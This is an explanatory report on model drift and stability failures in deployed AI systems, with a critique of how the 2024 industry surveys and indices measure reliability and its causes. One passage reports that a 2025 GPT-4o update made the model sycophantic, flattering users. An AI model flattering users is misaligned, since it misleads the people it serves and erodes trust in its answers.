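# Model drift and stability failures in deployed AI systems: what the 2024 industry indices and other evidence say about their causes

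## What counts as drift and what counts as a stability failure

Model drift is a lasting change in how a deployed machine-learning model performs its task, or how well. A deployed model is one that does real work, such as scoring loan applications or answering customers' questions. A stability failure is a harmful inconsistency in the behaviour of a deployed system, whether or not drift caused it. If a chatbot gives a correct dosage in the morning and a wrong one an hour later, that is a stability failure, even if the chatbot itself has not changed.

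When a model's results get worse, the cause may be a changed market, a broken data feed, a new version of the model, a server bug, or chance. People call most of these "drift". *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) describes model drift as worse performance or changed behaviour "without specifying a cause". This description matches how people use the word, but that usage is a problem because it leaves unclear what changed.

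### Why a frozen model gets worse

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After launch many models run with those weights fixed. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, observe that such a model reflects the world as it was when the model was formed, while the world goes on changing. Error is not a property of the weights alone. It is an average over the cases that arrive, and each case counts as right or wrong against ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome:

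error at time t = Σ P_t(x) × P_t(Y ≠ f(x) | x), summed over all inputs x

Here X stands for the inputs (an applicant's income and debts), Y for the correct output (whether the applicant repays), f for the frozen model, and P_t for a probability at time t. Both probabilities depend on t, so the model's error can change even though its weights stay fixed.

Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between an input and its correct output, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law, after which a different set of taxpayer attributes goes with the class "compliant". *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, uses the same two definitions.

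Label shift is a change in P(Y), which is how common each correct answer is. Webb and colleagues point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too. In one of their examples, a factory makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate, and then halves the defect rate of one of them. The overall defect rate falls to 7.5% because of concept drift in the improved product.

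*Active learning for data streams* (2023) gives influenza as a typical example of label shift, because its frequency varies with seasons and outbreaks. To see how this affects a frozen diagnostic model, consider a hypothetical case in which 90% of flu patients and 5% of other patients have a fever. When 1% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 15% chance of having it. When an outbreak raises that share to 10%, the chance rises to about 67%. The symptoms of flu haven't changed, but P(Y|X), the probability of flu given a fever, has, so "label shift" and "concept drift" both describe the outbreak correctly.

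Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of a model's outputs, as when a lender's model starts to reject 15% of applicants instead of 10%. A team can detect it without waiting for ground truth. But Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, caution that prediction drift alone does not establish that performance has worsened. Prediction drift can also fail to reveal worse performance. A frozen model that gives repeatable outputs shows it only if the input data change, so pure concept drift leaves both inputs and predictions unchanged while more of the predictions become wrong.

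These names are not standard. Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution P(X,Y), and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) follows this usage because a growing number of publications do. Webb and colleagues prefer "class drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and mention "prior probability shift" as another name for it, but *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses "prior probability shift" for a change in class proportions, which is label shift. So a company that reports "concept drift" may mean only that its data changed. The narrow sense, a change in P(Y|X), is better for tracing causes because a new mix of applicants and a new relation between income and repayment need different repairs.

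Sources also disagree about whether seasonal change counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts only unforeseeable change as concept drift, so hotter weather every summer is part of the concept, whereas *Active learning for data streams* includes recurring concepts among its types of drift. Whether a seasonal change looks like drift also depends on the reference data, the earlier data with which a team compares live data. January's flu cases look like drift when compared with last July's, but not when compared with last January's. Drift can also be sudden. A tax reform can take effect overnight, and researchers call that abrupt drift.

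### A loan model with fixed weights

Suppose a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan is wrong about 5% of low-risk applicants and 20% of high-risk applicants. If 80% of applicants are low-risk and 20% are high-risk, the model's overall error rate is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 8%.

If the high-risk share then rises to 30%, the error becomes 0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 20%, or 9.5%. This is data drift, because the share of high-risk applicants has grown while the model's error rate on each group has stayed the same. Data drift can also reduce the overall error. If the high-risk share fell to 10%, the error would drop to 6.5%.

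Suppose instead that the shares stay fixed and the error on high-risk applicants doubles to 40%. Overall error becomes 4% + 8%, or 12%. This pattern suggests concept drift. For example, interest rates may have gone up, so that people with the same incomes and debts as last year's borrowers now default. But the same increase could also come from data drift within the high-risk group, if it now contains harder cases, or from a faulty data feed that corrupts the group's records.

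When both changes happen together, the error is 3.5% + 12%, or 15.5%, a rise of 7.5 percentage points. Separately, the two changes add 1.5 and 4 points, for a total of 5.5. The other 2 points arise because the higher error rate also applies to the additional high-risk applicants, and assigning them to data drift or concept drift is a matter of convention. Any claim that one kind of drift accounts for a given share of a decline therefore needs a rule for dividing this overlap.

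An overall figure can also hide a serious change. If the high-risk error doubles while the high-risk share halves to 10%, overall error rises only from 8% to 8.5%. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, note that failures often occur in one subset of the inputs, where global performance measures do not reveal them.

Researchers have disagreed about which change matters more. According to Webb and colleagues, Kelly and others considered changes in P(Y|X) the most important because the model must then be updated to stay accurate. Tsymbal argued that changes in P(X) matter too, because accuracy on a type of case becomes more important as that type becomes more frequent. The loan figures fit both views. Concept drift leaves the lender with an outdated model, while data drift makes the model's existing weakness on high-risk applicants matter more. Retraining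 after data drift will help only if the new data contain information that distinguishes good high-risk borrowers from bad ones.

### Faults, updates and chance

The formula for the error holds only if the true inputs reach the model and the same model computes every answer. In a working system either condition can fail. Here is one example of each kind of change, all from an imaginary lender:

| Kind of change | Example | Weights |
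|---|---|---|
| Data drift | More people with heavy debts apply | Unchanged |
| Label shift | A larger share of applicants would default | Unchanged |
| Concept drift | People with the same incomes and debts default more often | Unchanged |
| Prediction drift | The model rejects 15% of applicants instead of 10% | Unchanged, unless a retrained model is the reason |
| Pipeline fault | A data feed drops applicants' existing debts | Unchanged |
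| Provider update | A vendor installs a retrained model, or rewrites its instructions | Changed by retraining, unchanged by new instructions |
| Serving fault | A server bug garbles some of the scores | Unchanged |
| Run-to-run variation | One application gets two different scores within a minute | Unchanged |

A pipeline fault is an error in collecting, transforming or delivering data that changes what the model receives. Leest and colleagues report the term "unnatural drift" for such errors, as opposed to the "natural" drift that comes from users and markets. The two can look identical on a chart of incoming data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats data quality problems separately from feature drift and concept drift. This separation is useful in practice because retraining on corrupted records builds the errors into the model.

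A provider update is a change to a hosted model or its instructions by the company that runs it. Some updates replace the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI says each such update involves new post-training, which is the training that follows a model's initial training on its main body of text. Other updates change only the settings or instructions around the model. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming assistant, and in April it added an instruction to keep answers short, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users found the product less intelligent even though the weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality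 Complaints* (2026), which relies on Anthropic's account. Customers may be unable to tell these two kinds of update apart. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a provider may put a new version behind an old model name without announcing it.

A serving fault is an error in the software or hardware that runs an unchanged model. For several days in August 2025, some people who wrote to Claude in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to a server misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. A failure can be both a serving fault and a provider update. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the assistant's old reasoning once after an idle hour, but a bug made it keep clearing the reasoning at every turn after that. This was a provider update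 because Anthropic changed the product deliberately, but also a serving fault because the damage came from faulty software around an unchanged model.

Run-to-run variation means different outputs from the same model and input at about the same time. It occurs even at temperature 0, where a language model always picks its most probable next word. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, can alter the order of the additions. The tiny difference that results may change which word the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*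 reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model and got 80 different outputs.

Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift". In her tests at temperature 0, the number of distinct answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was about 24% of the number of runs. She did not compare this result with a later period, so it cannot show a lasting change. Her measure also counts a harmless rewording as a difference. Whether such variation is a stability failure depends on the use. It does no harm when the model is writing a haiku, but it does when the model gives different decisions on the same loan application.

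Changes caused by the current date fit none of these categories well. Some language models receive the date in a hidden system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the user's text. *Dating the Model* (2026) varied that date across a year for one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a standard multiple-choice test. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy was 0.78% of the mean, compared with 0.61% when batch size varied. The effect is small, but a frozen model can score differently from one day to the next because the date in its prompt has changed.

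### Symptom, mechanism and root cause

Suppose the lender's web team changes a form to ask applicants for yearly instead of monthly income, and doesn't tell the people who run the model. The incomes the model receives are now about twelve times larger, so it rates weak applicants as safe, and months later their loans default. The symptom is what people observe, which here is the fall in accuracy. The mechanism is the process that produced the symptom, which here is the change in inputs. The root cause is the earliest correctable condition without which the failure would not have happened. In this case, it is the web team's failure to tell the model's owners about the form change.

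An analyst who tracks accuracy would classify this case as performance degradation, a monitoring engineer who sees the distribution of incomes jump would call it data drift, and an auditor who talks to the web team would call it a communication failure. All three would be right, but over a hundred such cases the engineer would count every one as drift and the auditor would count none. Even "data drift" describes only the recorded incomes here, because the applicants and their actual incomes haven't changed.

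The same change can be a mechanism to one observer and a symptom to another. A change in inputs was the mechanism in the loan case, but it is the symptom in an example from Leest and colleagues. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and a drift alert goes off when page visits by younger users suddenly drop. Several causes could produce the same alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format without notice, leaving the model to work from stale values, in which case the pipeline needs repair. Naveed and colleagues find that visible degradation in a whole system can likewise start upstream in the data, in the model, in the serving path or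 downstream in the application that uses the output.

Investigators can disagree about what "correctable" means in the definition. A company can't stop a competitor's sale, so one investigator will write that the market shifted, while another will look for something the company did control, such as its failure to plan for retraining.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is similarly loose about causes. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI believes, but has not shown, that this happened because several changes together weakened the main signal that had held flattery in check. One of those changes was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A reader could classify the case as a failure of training,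 testing or management.

Investigators can also stop too early. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software on one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers traced the fault to a mismatch in numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. Anthropic then discovered that the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

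## What the 2024 indices asked and found

Anthropic's engineers needed months, and access to their own servers, to find that bug. People who compile industry indices, which are reports that collect figures on how companies build and use AI, have no such access. Their figures on deployed systems come mostly from questionnaires, which can show that companies worry about unreliable models or have adopted safeguards. To learn about causes, researchers would also have to ask which deployed models had failed and why. Two surveys from 2024, the one behind Stanford's AI Index and the State of Production ML, did not include that question.

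### The Stanford AI Index

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, the seventh edition of a report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compiles data from many organisations on research, investment, regulation and public opinion. None of its ten main takeaways concerns models that get worse after launch. The closest is that leading developers test their models against different responsible-AI benchmarks, which makes the models hard to compare. That analysis covers only the results that developers published when they released each model, so it could not reveal later changes.

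One short item in the index deals with change over time. It appears in the second chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024), and summarises a study in which the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did worse on several tasks than the March version. Stanford HAI links the subject to developers' updates and says there was little research on their effects. It adds that a weaker ability to follow instructions "potentially explains" the declines, but does not say what in the updates weakened that ability. The item covers only OpenAI's models, not the models that banks or hospitals run themselves.

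The company figures are in the third chapter, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024), which presents part of a survey that Stanford researchers ran with Accenture, a consulting firm, in February and March 2024. "Responsible AI" is the usual name for efforts to limit the harm AI systems do through bias, privacy breaches, errors and the like. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully and includes the questionnaire. Four of its seven authors worked for Accenture and three for Stanford.

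Executives answered on behalf of the 1,000 companies in the sample, each with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Most of the eligible titles were at board or chief-officer level, but a vice-president or director of AI engineering who reported to one of those officers also qualified. The questionnaire lists 22 countries and 19 industries. A recruitment firm found respondents through LinkedIn and other channels and rewarded them for taking part. According to Reuel, the team received more than 15,897 responses, so roughly one in sixteen was included in the final sample.

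The questionnaire ended early for companies with no plans to use AI, for executives with no visibility into decisions about responsible AI, and for anyone who saw no relevant AI risk and expected no AI regulation within five years. The percentages therefore exclude the least worried companies, and neither publication gives their number. If 450 of the 1,000 remaining companies selected a risk, counting 100 of these excluded companies would lower its share from 45% to 41%.

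Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. People who agree to answer a survey on responsible AI may care about it more than those who decline, and executives may describe their companies too favourably. To reduce overly favourable answers, the researchers kept responses anonymous and asked some questions indirectly. They could do less about executives' limited knowledge of their companies' practices. A chief risk officer can say whether the company has a policy on AI, but may not know whether an engineer compares this week's loan applications with last year's.

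### Reliability as a risk

Forty-five percent of respondents selected reliability as a risk relevant to their AI systems. Only privacy and data governance (51%) and security (47%) ranked higher. The option read "Reliability risks (e.g., output errors, hallucinations, model failure)". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The word "drift" does not appear anywhere in the questionnaire.

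All three examples are faults that a model can have at launch. "Model failure" might include drift, but nobody can tell how many respondents read it that way. An executive who feared that a new chatbot would invent a refund policy would have selected the same option as one who had seen a fraud model grow less accurate over two years. The question also covered "current and future" systems, so a company could select reliability because of something it planned to build, without ever having seen a deployed model fail.

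The share of companies that selected reliability was 55% in the survey's "rest of the world" group, 47% in North America, 45% in Europe, 41% in Asia and 37% in Latin America, though Reuel warns that not all regional differences are statistically significant. Asian companies selected the most risks on average, 4.99, but chose reliability less often than European or North American companies. So a tendency to select more risks overall does not explain the pattern. Differences in the kinds of AI these companies use might explain it, but the published results do not include a test of this.

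### Reliability as a set of safeguards

The researchers then asked the companies that had chosen reliability, about 450 of them, how far they applied six measures:

- ways of handling model errors and answers in which the model has low confidence
- backup plans to keep the system available
- red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- defences against adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to fool a model
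- confidence scores for the model's outputs
- test cases that cover a wide range of situations

None of these six measures is drift monitoring. The lender whose model misjudges applicants after interest rates rise could have all six in place and still miss the problem. Its backup server would be ready, and its red team might find nothing to exploit. The confidence scores would not move, because this is pure concept drift. The model would pass its old test cases, because their "correct" answers date from before the rate rise. A lender with none of the six could still catch the drift by checking its predictions against actual repayments every month.

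Companies could use some of the measures to detect drift. A team that tracked confidence scores over time might notice data drift when unfamiliar applicants arrived, and a team that kept adding recent cases to its tests might notice concept drift. The questionnaire doesn't cover either practice.

Companies that chose reliability had fully adopted an average of only 2.16 of the six measures. Of these companies, 12% had none fully in place, 75% had one to three, and 13% had more than three. Companies in communication, media and technology averaged 2.35, those in financial services 2.14, and those in aerospace, automotive and transport 1.86. The index chapter doesn't break these figures down by measure, so readers can't tell whether the typical company had backup plans and test cases or something else.

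In an appendix, Reuel and colleagues estimate how a company's overall score for safeguards varied with the risks it had selected, which provides a rough test of whether companies that worry about reliability are better protected. Selecting reliability was associated with a score 0.13 points higher on a scale of 100, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2.3 points lower to 2.6 points higher, so there was no detectable difference. The test isn't entirely fair, because the researchers graded each company only on measures against the risks it had selected, and those differed between companies. Still, the result doesn't support treating concern about reliability as a sign that safeguards exist.

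Some 88% of respondents also agreed that developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products, will be responsible for mitigating all the associated risks, rather than the companies using the models. This arrangement would be awkward after a provider update, because the developer can test a new version on its own benchmarks but usually doesn't know which of a customer's loans went bad or which of its support tickets were reopened, while the customer does have that information. Reuel and colleagues also report that 72% saw employees and end-users as critical in identifying and mitigating risks such as hallucinations, which suggests that many companies expected the people who received bad outputs to report them.

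### Where the questionnaire deals with monitoring

The questionnaire includes practices closer to drift monitoring, but under other headings. The researchers asked each company only about measures for the risks it had selected, so a company that worried about reliability might never have seen those practices.

| Practice | Heading | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Regular data audits and updates to keep data relevant | Data quality | Those that chose privacy and data governance (51%) |
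| Version control to track changes to models | Accountability | Those that chose accountability (26%) |
| Regular reviews of a model against its original objectives | Accountability | Those that chose accountability (26%) |
| Monitoring of usage for signs of misuse | Human interaction | Those that chose human interaction (35%) |
| Monitoring of prompts, responses and model behaviour | Generative AI | Users and developers of generative AI |
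| Monitoring and control after deployment | Organisational processes | Companies in general, whichever risks they chose |

Under this rule, a company that feared model failure but not copyright claims would have skipped the question on version control, because that question fell under accountability risk, which the questionnaire illustrated with "IP/copyright violations". Yet a record of versions is one of the first things an investigator needs to tell a provider update from data drift.

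Data audits are the closest thing to a check for data drift. The question covers both training data and the data a system receives in use. It also mentions completeness, consistency and accuracy, so it partly covers pipeline faults. Companies that answered it had fully adopted an average of 2.2 out of six data measures, and fewer than 0.6% had adopted all six. These figures include legal checks and documentation as well as audits. A company that audits its data once a year could also truthfully answer that it does so regularly, even though a broken feed could corrupt the inputs for eleven months before the next audit.

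Question 25 is the only one that asks every kind of company what it does after deployment. Reuel and colleagues define monitoring and control as ongoing oversight to ensure that systems work as intended, with mechanisms for "detecting and correcting deviations". That would include drift detection. The respondent had to pick one of five answers, each of which corresponds to a level in the researchers' scheme:

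1. No specific monitoring or control process.
2. Some general monitoring by an MLOps or similar team. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the engineering work of running models in production.
3. A central plan for responsible-AI monitoring, which the company has defined or is still rolling out.
4. A responsible-AI monitoring system in full operation.
5. A system in full operation that the company has also optimised to find new risks proactively and continuously.

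Drift detection is the sort of work an MLOps team does, which puts it at level 2. Level 2 earns 25 points out of 100 and level 3 earns 50, so a bank whose engineers check predictions against repayments every night, but which has no separate responsible-AI programme, would get half as many points as a bank that has written a plan and not finished carrying it out. The scale measures how far monitoring has become part of corporate governance. Even a level 5 score gives little information about drift, because the "new risks" that such a company continuously looks for could be new forms of misuse or discrimination.

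The answers to question 25, and to the two questions on monitoring generative AI, appear in neither the index chapter nor the paper. The paper has charts on how companies identify risks, how they train their staff and which safeguards they apply, but no charts or percentages on monitoring after deployment. The results may have been published elsewhere. Until they are found, the survey provides no figure for the share of large companies that monitor their deployed models, continuously or otherwise.

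The answers seem to count towards a broader score for organisational maturity, although the question numbers in the scoring rules don't match the printed questionnaire and the items have to be matched by subject. The score averages subjects such as governance, staff training, cybersecurity and monitoring, so a company can score well with no monitoring at all. If it earned zero for monitoring and 75 points on every other subject, it would average 65.6 across the eight subjects mentioned in the paper's text, or 66.7 across the nine listed in its table. Both are above 62.5, the threshold for "Managed", the second-highest of five levels. Most companies in the survey reached that level, but this doesn't establish whether they monitor their models.

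### The operational maturity score

Reuel and colleagues calculated a second score, for operational maturity, from the specific safeguards that companies reported. A company received 100 points for each safeguard it required for all its relevant AI systems and 0 for any other answer. Its score was the average over the safeguards that applied to it. The mean score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored 0. Only 0.8% reached the top level, "Optimized", which starts at 87.5.

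A company reached the top operational level because its executive said that nearly every listed safeguard was fully in place. The researchers take such a company to be one that "continuously monitors and evaluates risks", but no one observed the companies monitoring anything, and the answer to question 25 counts towards the organisational score. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't show how many large companies monitor their AI continuously.

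A company scored on twelve measures needs eleven in full operation to reach the top level, because ten would give it only 83.3 points. A company that monitors every model around the clock but is still rolling out two other safeguards misses the top level. One that is still rolling out all twelve scores 0, the same as a company that has done nothing.

Companies that selected more risks also tended to score lower, by about 0.65 points for each additional risk, a small but statistically significant difference. Reuel and colleagues suggest that more risks are harder to manage. The scoring method may also contribute, since a company that overlooks a risk is not assessed on its safeguards against it. A company that had thought carefully about its AI systems could therefore score lower than one that hadn't.

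Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* (2024) applies a different scale to the same survey. It found that 8% of the companies had established principles for responsible AI, 78% had built a programme, 14% had put responsible AI into practice, and none had reached the top level, "pioneer". Accenture's *Responsible AI* describes a pioneer as a company that anticipates problems, keeps improving, and considers its suppliers and customers as well as its own operations. The share of companies at the top level is therefore 9% on the organisational maturity scale, 0.8% on the operational maturity scale and zero on Accenture's scale.

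These scales can help a company compare its policies with those of others, but none of the three top shares measures how many companies monitor for drift. Accenture lists "ongoing monitoring and compliance" among five priorities for companies that want to advance. This recommendation comes from a firm that sells advice on the subject. It may well be sound, but it isn't evidence about how many companies monitor their models or why models fail.

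### What practitioners said

The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *The State of Production ML in 2024* (2024) reports on a survey of 177 people, most of whom build or run machine-learning systems. Machine-learning engineers made up 44%, data scientists 23%, MLOps engineers 19% and top executives 2%. About 38% worked at organisations with fewer than 250 employees, most of which would have been too small for the Stanford survey. The institute's page lists no sponsor.

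The most common difficulty was "machine learning monitoring and observability", which 45% selected. Observability means being able to work out what is happening inside a running system from its logs and measurements. Gaps in tools for putting models into production came second at 33%, followed by accessing training data and building production-grade pipelines at 32% each.

The share of practitioners who found monitoring a challenge matches the share of executives who chose reliability as a risk, 45%, only by coincidence. Executives chose risks that seemed relevant to their companies, while practitioners named tasks that gave them trouble, so the two figures cannot be added together or used to confirm each other. The practitioners' figure is also hard to interpret. Someone might find monitoring a challenge because the company has none, because ground truth arrives months late, or because a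 working monitor produces too many false alarms. Likewise, the 32% who had trouble building pipelines were not necessarily reporting pipeline faults in deployed systems.

The answer closest to model drift was a write-in, "Model consistency (re-training / catastrophic forgetting)". Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model loses an earlier skill while learning from new data. About 1% of respondents gave this answer, or one or two people in a survey of this size. Drift wasn't a listed option, and respondents tend to choose from the list, so the low count doesn't show that the problem is rare.

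Among the answers on monitoring tools, 52% named a system built in-house. The most popular packaged product, Evidently AI, had 19%. These figures cover only people who answered the question, and the published list of answers doesn't include "none", so people whose companies had no monitoring may have left it blank. The 52% therefore doesn't measure how many companies monitor their models. It also doesn't show what the in-house systems do. One might compare live data with reference data every hour, while another might only raise an alarm when a server stops responding, which would miss every kind of drift.

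The survey was also small, with between 81 and 170 people answering each question, so the 52% represents between 42 and 88 people. If the sample were random, the margin of error for the 45% who struggled with monitoring would be about plus or minus 7.5 percentage points with 170 answers, and 11 with 81. But the sample wasn't random, and people with a strong interest in running models were probably more likely to take part.

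The survey has better information on how companies release new models. Of the respondents' organisations, 42% used A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, 30% used progressive rollouts, which extend a new version to users in stages, and 26% used canary deployments, which try a new version on a small share of traffic first. These methods can catch a company's own bad update before it reaches everyone. They offer no protection when conditions change after a model is deployed, and little when an outside provider replaces a hosted model without notice. Provider changes matter for these respondents because nearly half worked with large language models, and OpenAI was the most common answer on managed model services, at 40%.

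Only 17% of the practitioners said their organisation kept an inventory of its AI systems, and 20% said it had a function for AI risk and governance. In the Stanford survey, 45.5% of executives reported an AI ethics board or equivalent. The difference in company size could account for much of this gap. Executives may also know of committees that engineers never deal with, or may count something as a governing body that engineers wouldn't. The inventory figure is more worrying for drift, because an organisation can't check a model it doesn't know it is running.

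### Comparing editions

Neither survey can show a trend by itself. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning treats its 2024 results as a baseline and doesn't compare them with an earlier year, although it has since issued a 2025 edition. For the AI Index, a trend would require the same company survey in later years, and there are signs that the source changed. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* (Luget, Asaftei and colleagues) presents a survey by McKinsey, another consulting firm, and refers readers to a section of the 2025 AI Index for more on companies and responsible AI. If that section uses McKinsey's data, any change from the 2024 figure of 45% could be due entirely to differences in the questions and the companies surveyed.

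Even if an identical survey found that the share of executives who choose reliability had risen to 60%, the cause would be unclear. Models might have become less stable, but it's just as possible that more companies had started using chatbots or that newspapers had run more stories about hallucinations. The table below shows which conclusions each item from 2024 can and can't support.

| Index and item | Sample | What the researchers asked | Was drift named? | Was cause measured? |
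|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2024, change in language models | Two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from a study that the index summarises | Whether performance differed between March and June 2023 | No, but change over time was the subject | No, the index suggests a possible mechanism |
| Stanford and Accenture survey, risks | Executives at 1,000 large companies | Which risks were relevant to current and future AI systems | No | No |
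| Stanford and Accenture survey, reliability measures | The 45% that chose reliability | How far the company applied six safeguards | No | No |
| Stanford and Accenture survey, question 25 | Executives from the same survey, answers missing from the index and the paper | Which of five levels of monitoring the company had after deployment | No | No |
| State of Production ML 2024, challenges | 81 to 170 practitioners | Which parts of running models in production were difficult | No | No |
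| State of Production ML 2024, monitoring tools | 81 to 170 practitioners | Which monitoring tool they used | No | No |

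## Industry reports that assign root causes

Some industry reports name causes. Their publishers include research organisations, data suppliers and software companies. The causes fall into seven broad groups: poor data, changed conditions, pipeline and integration faults, missing maintenance, missing monitoring, unclear ownership, and the model itself.

Changed conditions and pipeline faults are mechanisms that increase a model's errors by altering its inputs or the correct answers. Missing maintenance, missing monitoring and unclear ownership are organisational conditions, which can't make a model worse on their own. A fraud model that nobody retrains or monitors will still catch the same share of fraud as long as customers and criminals behave as they did before.

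The other labels are ambiguous. "Poor data" may mean mislabeled training data, which weakens a model from launch, or a broken data feed, which makes a good model worse later. "The model itself" may mean a model that was never accurate enough or one that a provider has since replaced. "Integration" sometimes refers to the connections between pieces of software and sometimes to whether employees use the tool.

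The same failure often involves both a mechanism and an organisational condition. Radixweb's *Field Intelligence Report on AI Failure* (2026) includes an example from Christopher Coussons, who runs a marketing firm. The accuracy of a client's product categorisation system fell to about 68% over three weeks, and nobody noticed until a customer found hiking boots among the formal shoes. Radixweb, which builds and maintains AI systems for clients, lists this case under missing monitoring.

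Missing monitoring can be called the root cause if the failure is that customers saw wrong categories for weeks, since a working monitor would have prevented most of that. But monitoring would not have prevented the fall in accuracy itself, which was caused by whatever changed during those three weeks. Coussons does not identify that change.

### RAND's study of failed projects

A widely quoted account of causes comes from RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, which the American research organisation published in August 2024. Its researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and universities, each with at least five years' experience of building AI or machine-learning models. From these interviews they derived five root causes, which ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* illustrates with examples from the study:

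- Leaders misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem. They may ask for an algorithm that sets a product's price without explaining that they want the highest profit margin, not the most sales.
- The organisation lacks suitable data. An online shop may have recorded which links people clicked, but not which other items were on the screen.
- Teams pursue the newest technology for its own sake. One interviewee's teams sometimes had to apply AI to data that a few if-then rules would have described.
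- The organisation has invested too little in infrastructure. Some models never left the test environment because they were incompatible with the production systems.
- The problem is too hard for current AI. Sales pitches can leave senior leaders with inflated expectations of what a model can do.

These examples describe projects that were misconceived, stuck or wasteful from the start, not models that worked well and then got worse. The study's table of contents doesn't mention drift, monitoring or maintenance either. Underinvestment in infrastructure is the most relevant to drift, because the engineers and tools that put a model into service often also keep it working.

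Project failure includes more than degradation after launch. Some projects never produce a finished model, while others address the wrong problem or cost more than they earn. ITPro's *Why do AI initiatives fail* quotes a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, that more than 40% of projects in agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) will fail by the end of 2027. Gartner's reasons are rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls, any of which can end a project even if its model performs as it did at launch. Degradation can also happen without project failure. If a bank notices its credit model getting worse and retrains it within a month, the model has drifted, but few people would call the project a failure.

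People often repeat the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects. RAND attributes the figure to "some estimates" and did not measure it in its interviews. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure the share of deployed models that get worse.

Another number from the study changed meaning as people repeated it. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that 84% of the industry interviewees cited leadership-driven problems as the primary cause of failure. Dataconomy's *Why 84 percent of AI projects fail and its not the technology* (2025) presents this share of interviewees as a share of failures, stating that "84% of AI implementation failures are leadership-driven, not technical".

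The share of respondents who name a cause as primary can differ greatly from the share of failures it accounts for. Suppose that each of 100 engineers has seen ten projects fail. Eighty-four of them each blame leadership for four failures, data for three and infrastructure for three, so they name leadership as the primary cause. The other 16 never blame leadership. Leadership is then named by 84% of the engineers but accounts for only 336 of the 1,000 failures, or about 34%.

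Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* puts the number of industry experts and engineers interviewed at over 50, so the 84% represents at least 42 people. They built models and were often describing decisions made by people above them. They may well be right about their leaders, but executives might have assigned blame differently. The interviewees also didn't have to show how a particular decision led to a particular failure.

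*Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem* treats the RAND result as part of a pattern. It cites a survey in which 91% of data leaders at large companies named culture and change management as the main obstacle to becoming "data-driven", while 9% named technology. The survey supports the view that organisations find AI hard to adopt, but it has little bearing on why a model already in use would lose accuracy.

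### Two surveys by companies that sell data services

Appen (2024), which sells training data and labelling services, commissioned Harris Poll to survey over 500 people who make IT decisions at US companies. AIwire's *AI Has a Data Problem, Appen Report Says* (2024) presents a decline in reported data accuracy as the main finding, and VentureBeat gives the averages as 63.5% in 2021 and 54.6% in 2024. About 48% of respondents named data management as a significant bottleneck, and reported bottlenecks in sourcing, cleaning and labelling data rose by ten percentage points in a year.

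The accuracy figures don't show that AI systems are decaying because their data is getting worse, since they are respondents' own reports and describe data rather than models. Appen's business and press release mainly concern the data companies use to build and adapt models. If 45% of a company's training labels are wrong, its model will probably be poor at launch, but those labels won't make it any worse a year later.

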